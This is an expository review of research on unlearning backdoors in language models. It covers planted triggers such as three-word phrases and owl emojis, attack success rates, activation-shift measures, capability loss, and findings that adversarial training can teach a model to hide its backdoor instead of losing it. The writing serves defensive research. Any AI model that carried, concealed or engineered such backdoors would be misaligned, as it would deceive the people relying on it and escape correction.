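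A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger could plant a different backdoor, unlearn it and hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether unlearning spreads in this way. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and studied eight backdoors of four kinds:

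- switching to French or German
- writing about something positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in upper or lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" for Bob. To remove one backdoor, the researchers put its trigger into 1% of the training texts and left the normal continuation in place. Training lasted 20 steps with 1,024 texts each, so the model saw only about 200 triggered texts. The researchers then tested every backdoor on 1,000 new texts. A control run on clean text alone left the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B intact, so any change came from the triggered texts.

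On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Suppression was often mutual, but the two name backdoors kept an average ASR near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, even though removing the name backdoors weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence relies on a more robust mechanism than one that produces a general behaviour.

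The effect also held across stages of training. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, and the researchers added the other six later. On the 8-billion-weight version, removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, reduced the ASR of the two older ones. A defender would want to do something close to this, but wouldn't know in advance which planted backdoor to choose.

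To explain when unlearning spreads, Bouger and colleagues compared how different removals change the model. For each attention head and each of the model's other main processing blocks, they measured the average distance between its activations before and after a removal, using texts that contain the trigger of backdoor $b$. If $\bar d_b^{(l)}$ is the shift of component $l$ after removing $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(l)}$ is its shift after removing another backdoor $b'$, the difference between the two removals is

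$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_l\left|\bar d_{b'}^{(l)}-\bar d_b^{(l)}\right|$$

For three components with shifts of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.00 in one case and 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 in the other, this "cross activation shift distance" is 0.10.

A smaller distance went with a lower ASR. The rank correlation, pooled over all backdoors and training steps, ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the six models. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. This supports the idea that a removal spreads when it changes the same parts of the model, but doesn't prove it, because the measure compares only the size of each shift, not its direction. A defender also can't use the measure to check for an unknown backdoor, since it requires the trigger and a completed removal for comparison.

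A bigger concern is that the triggers share a form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text. In one test with a different form, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive writing with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably affected the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. Some unlearning can therefore spread between different forms of trigger, but the evidence comes from only one pair. An attacker who knows about the defence could also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.

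### Capability loss in language models

Unlearning itself did little harm to the models' general performance in these experiments. Bouger and colleagues tested every model on science questions (ARC-Easy), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge. After backdoor removal, no model scored more than 0.7 points below its control on any of the three tests.

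The earlier training that planted the backdoors was sometimes much more expensive. The MMLU scores were:

| Model | Original | With backdoors | Control | After removing one backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.7–54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5–69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1–62.7 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5–49.9 |

Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to continued pretraining on web text. The control can't confirm this, because it also started from the backdoored model. Training a never-poisoned copy of the model on the same text would show how much of the drop comes from the backdoors. This matters for the proposed defence because a defender who plants a backdoor in order to remove it ends up with the drop from both steps.

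Xu and colleagues did train such twins, in an exploratory test of fine-tuning and fine-pruning on language models. The backdoor made the model write a fixed text after a rare token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the repairs removed the backdoor in 14 of 16 runs but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 11.46 points, only about 1.4 more than the twin lost. A single Llama-3.2-3B model lost about 9 points, slightly less than its twin. Most of the damage therefore came from the repair and would have affected a healthy model too. Xu and colleagues chose settings that no one would deploy and draw no conclusion from this test, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about BEEAR or other careful repairs.

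Multiple-choice scores also measure only some of what a language model does. A repair could make answers longer or weaken the model's Portuguese without changing those scores.

### Can imperfect triggers make a backdoor more precise?

Any method that trains a model to behave normally on stand-in triggers that resemble the real one could teach it to ignore the whole family of triggers, or only to tell the stand-ins from the real trigger. The training data can't rule out the second outcome because they don't contain the real trigger. The Input-Aware attack deliberately produces that outcome through cross-trigger training.

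The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study found that adversarial training could teach language models to recognise their real triggers better, hiding the unwanted behaviour instead of removing it.

BEEAR's result on the Mistral model, whose backdoor came from the *Sleeper Agents* data, is evidence that this outcome can be avoided. BEEAR perturbs embeddings, whereas the earlier adversarial training used prompts. An embedding perturbation can imitate a trigger's effect inside the model without resembling its words, so the model may have less chance to learn the trigger's exact wording.

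Bouger and colleagues' results also count against the objection, because training on one trigger often suppressed others. But the backdoors that survived already had attack success rates near 100%, so the test could not show whether the models had become better at recognising those triggers.

For image models, the evidence suggests that unlearning is incomplete more than that the model recognises the trigger more precisely. When Zhu and colleagues added a small optimised perturbation to triggered BadNets images, the ASR after plain adversarial training rose from 17.30% to 95.10%. If the backdoor had narrowed to the exact trigger, altered versions should have failed while the original still worked. Full BI-BAU kept the ASR at 2.20% in the same test, so better stand-ins and constraints on the weights can prevent this failure.

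Testing the objection directly would require measuring how a language model responds to the exact trigger and to variants increasingly different from it, before and after the repair. If the repair had sharpened the model's recognition of the trigger, the model would respond less to the variants afterward, while the exact trigger would still work.
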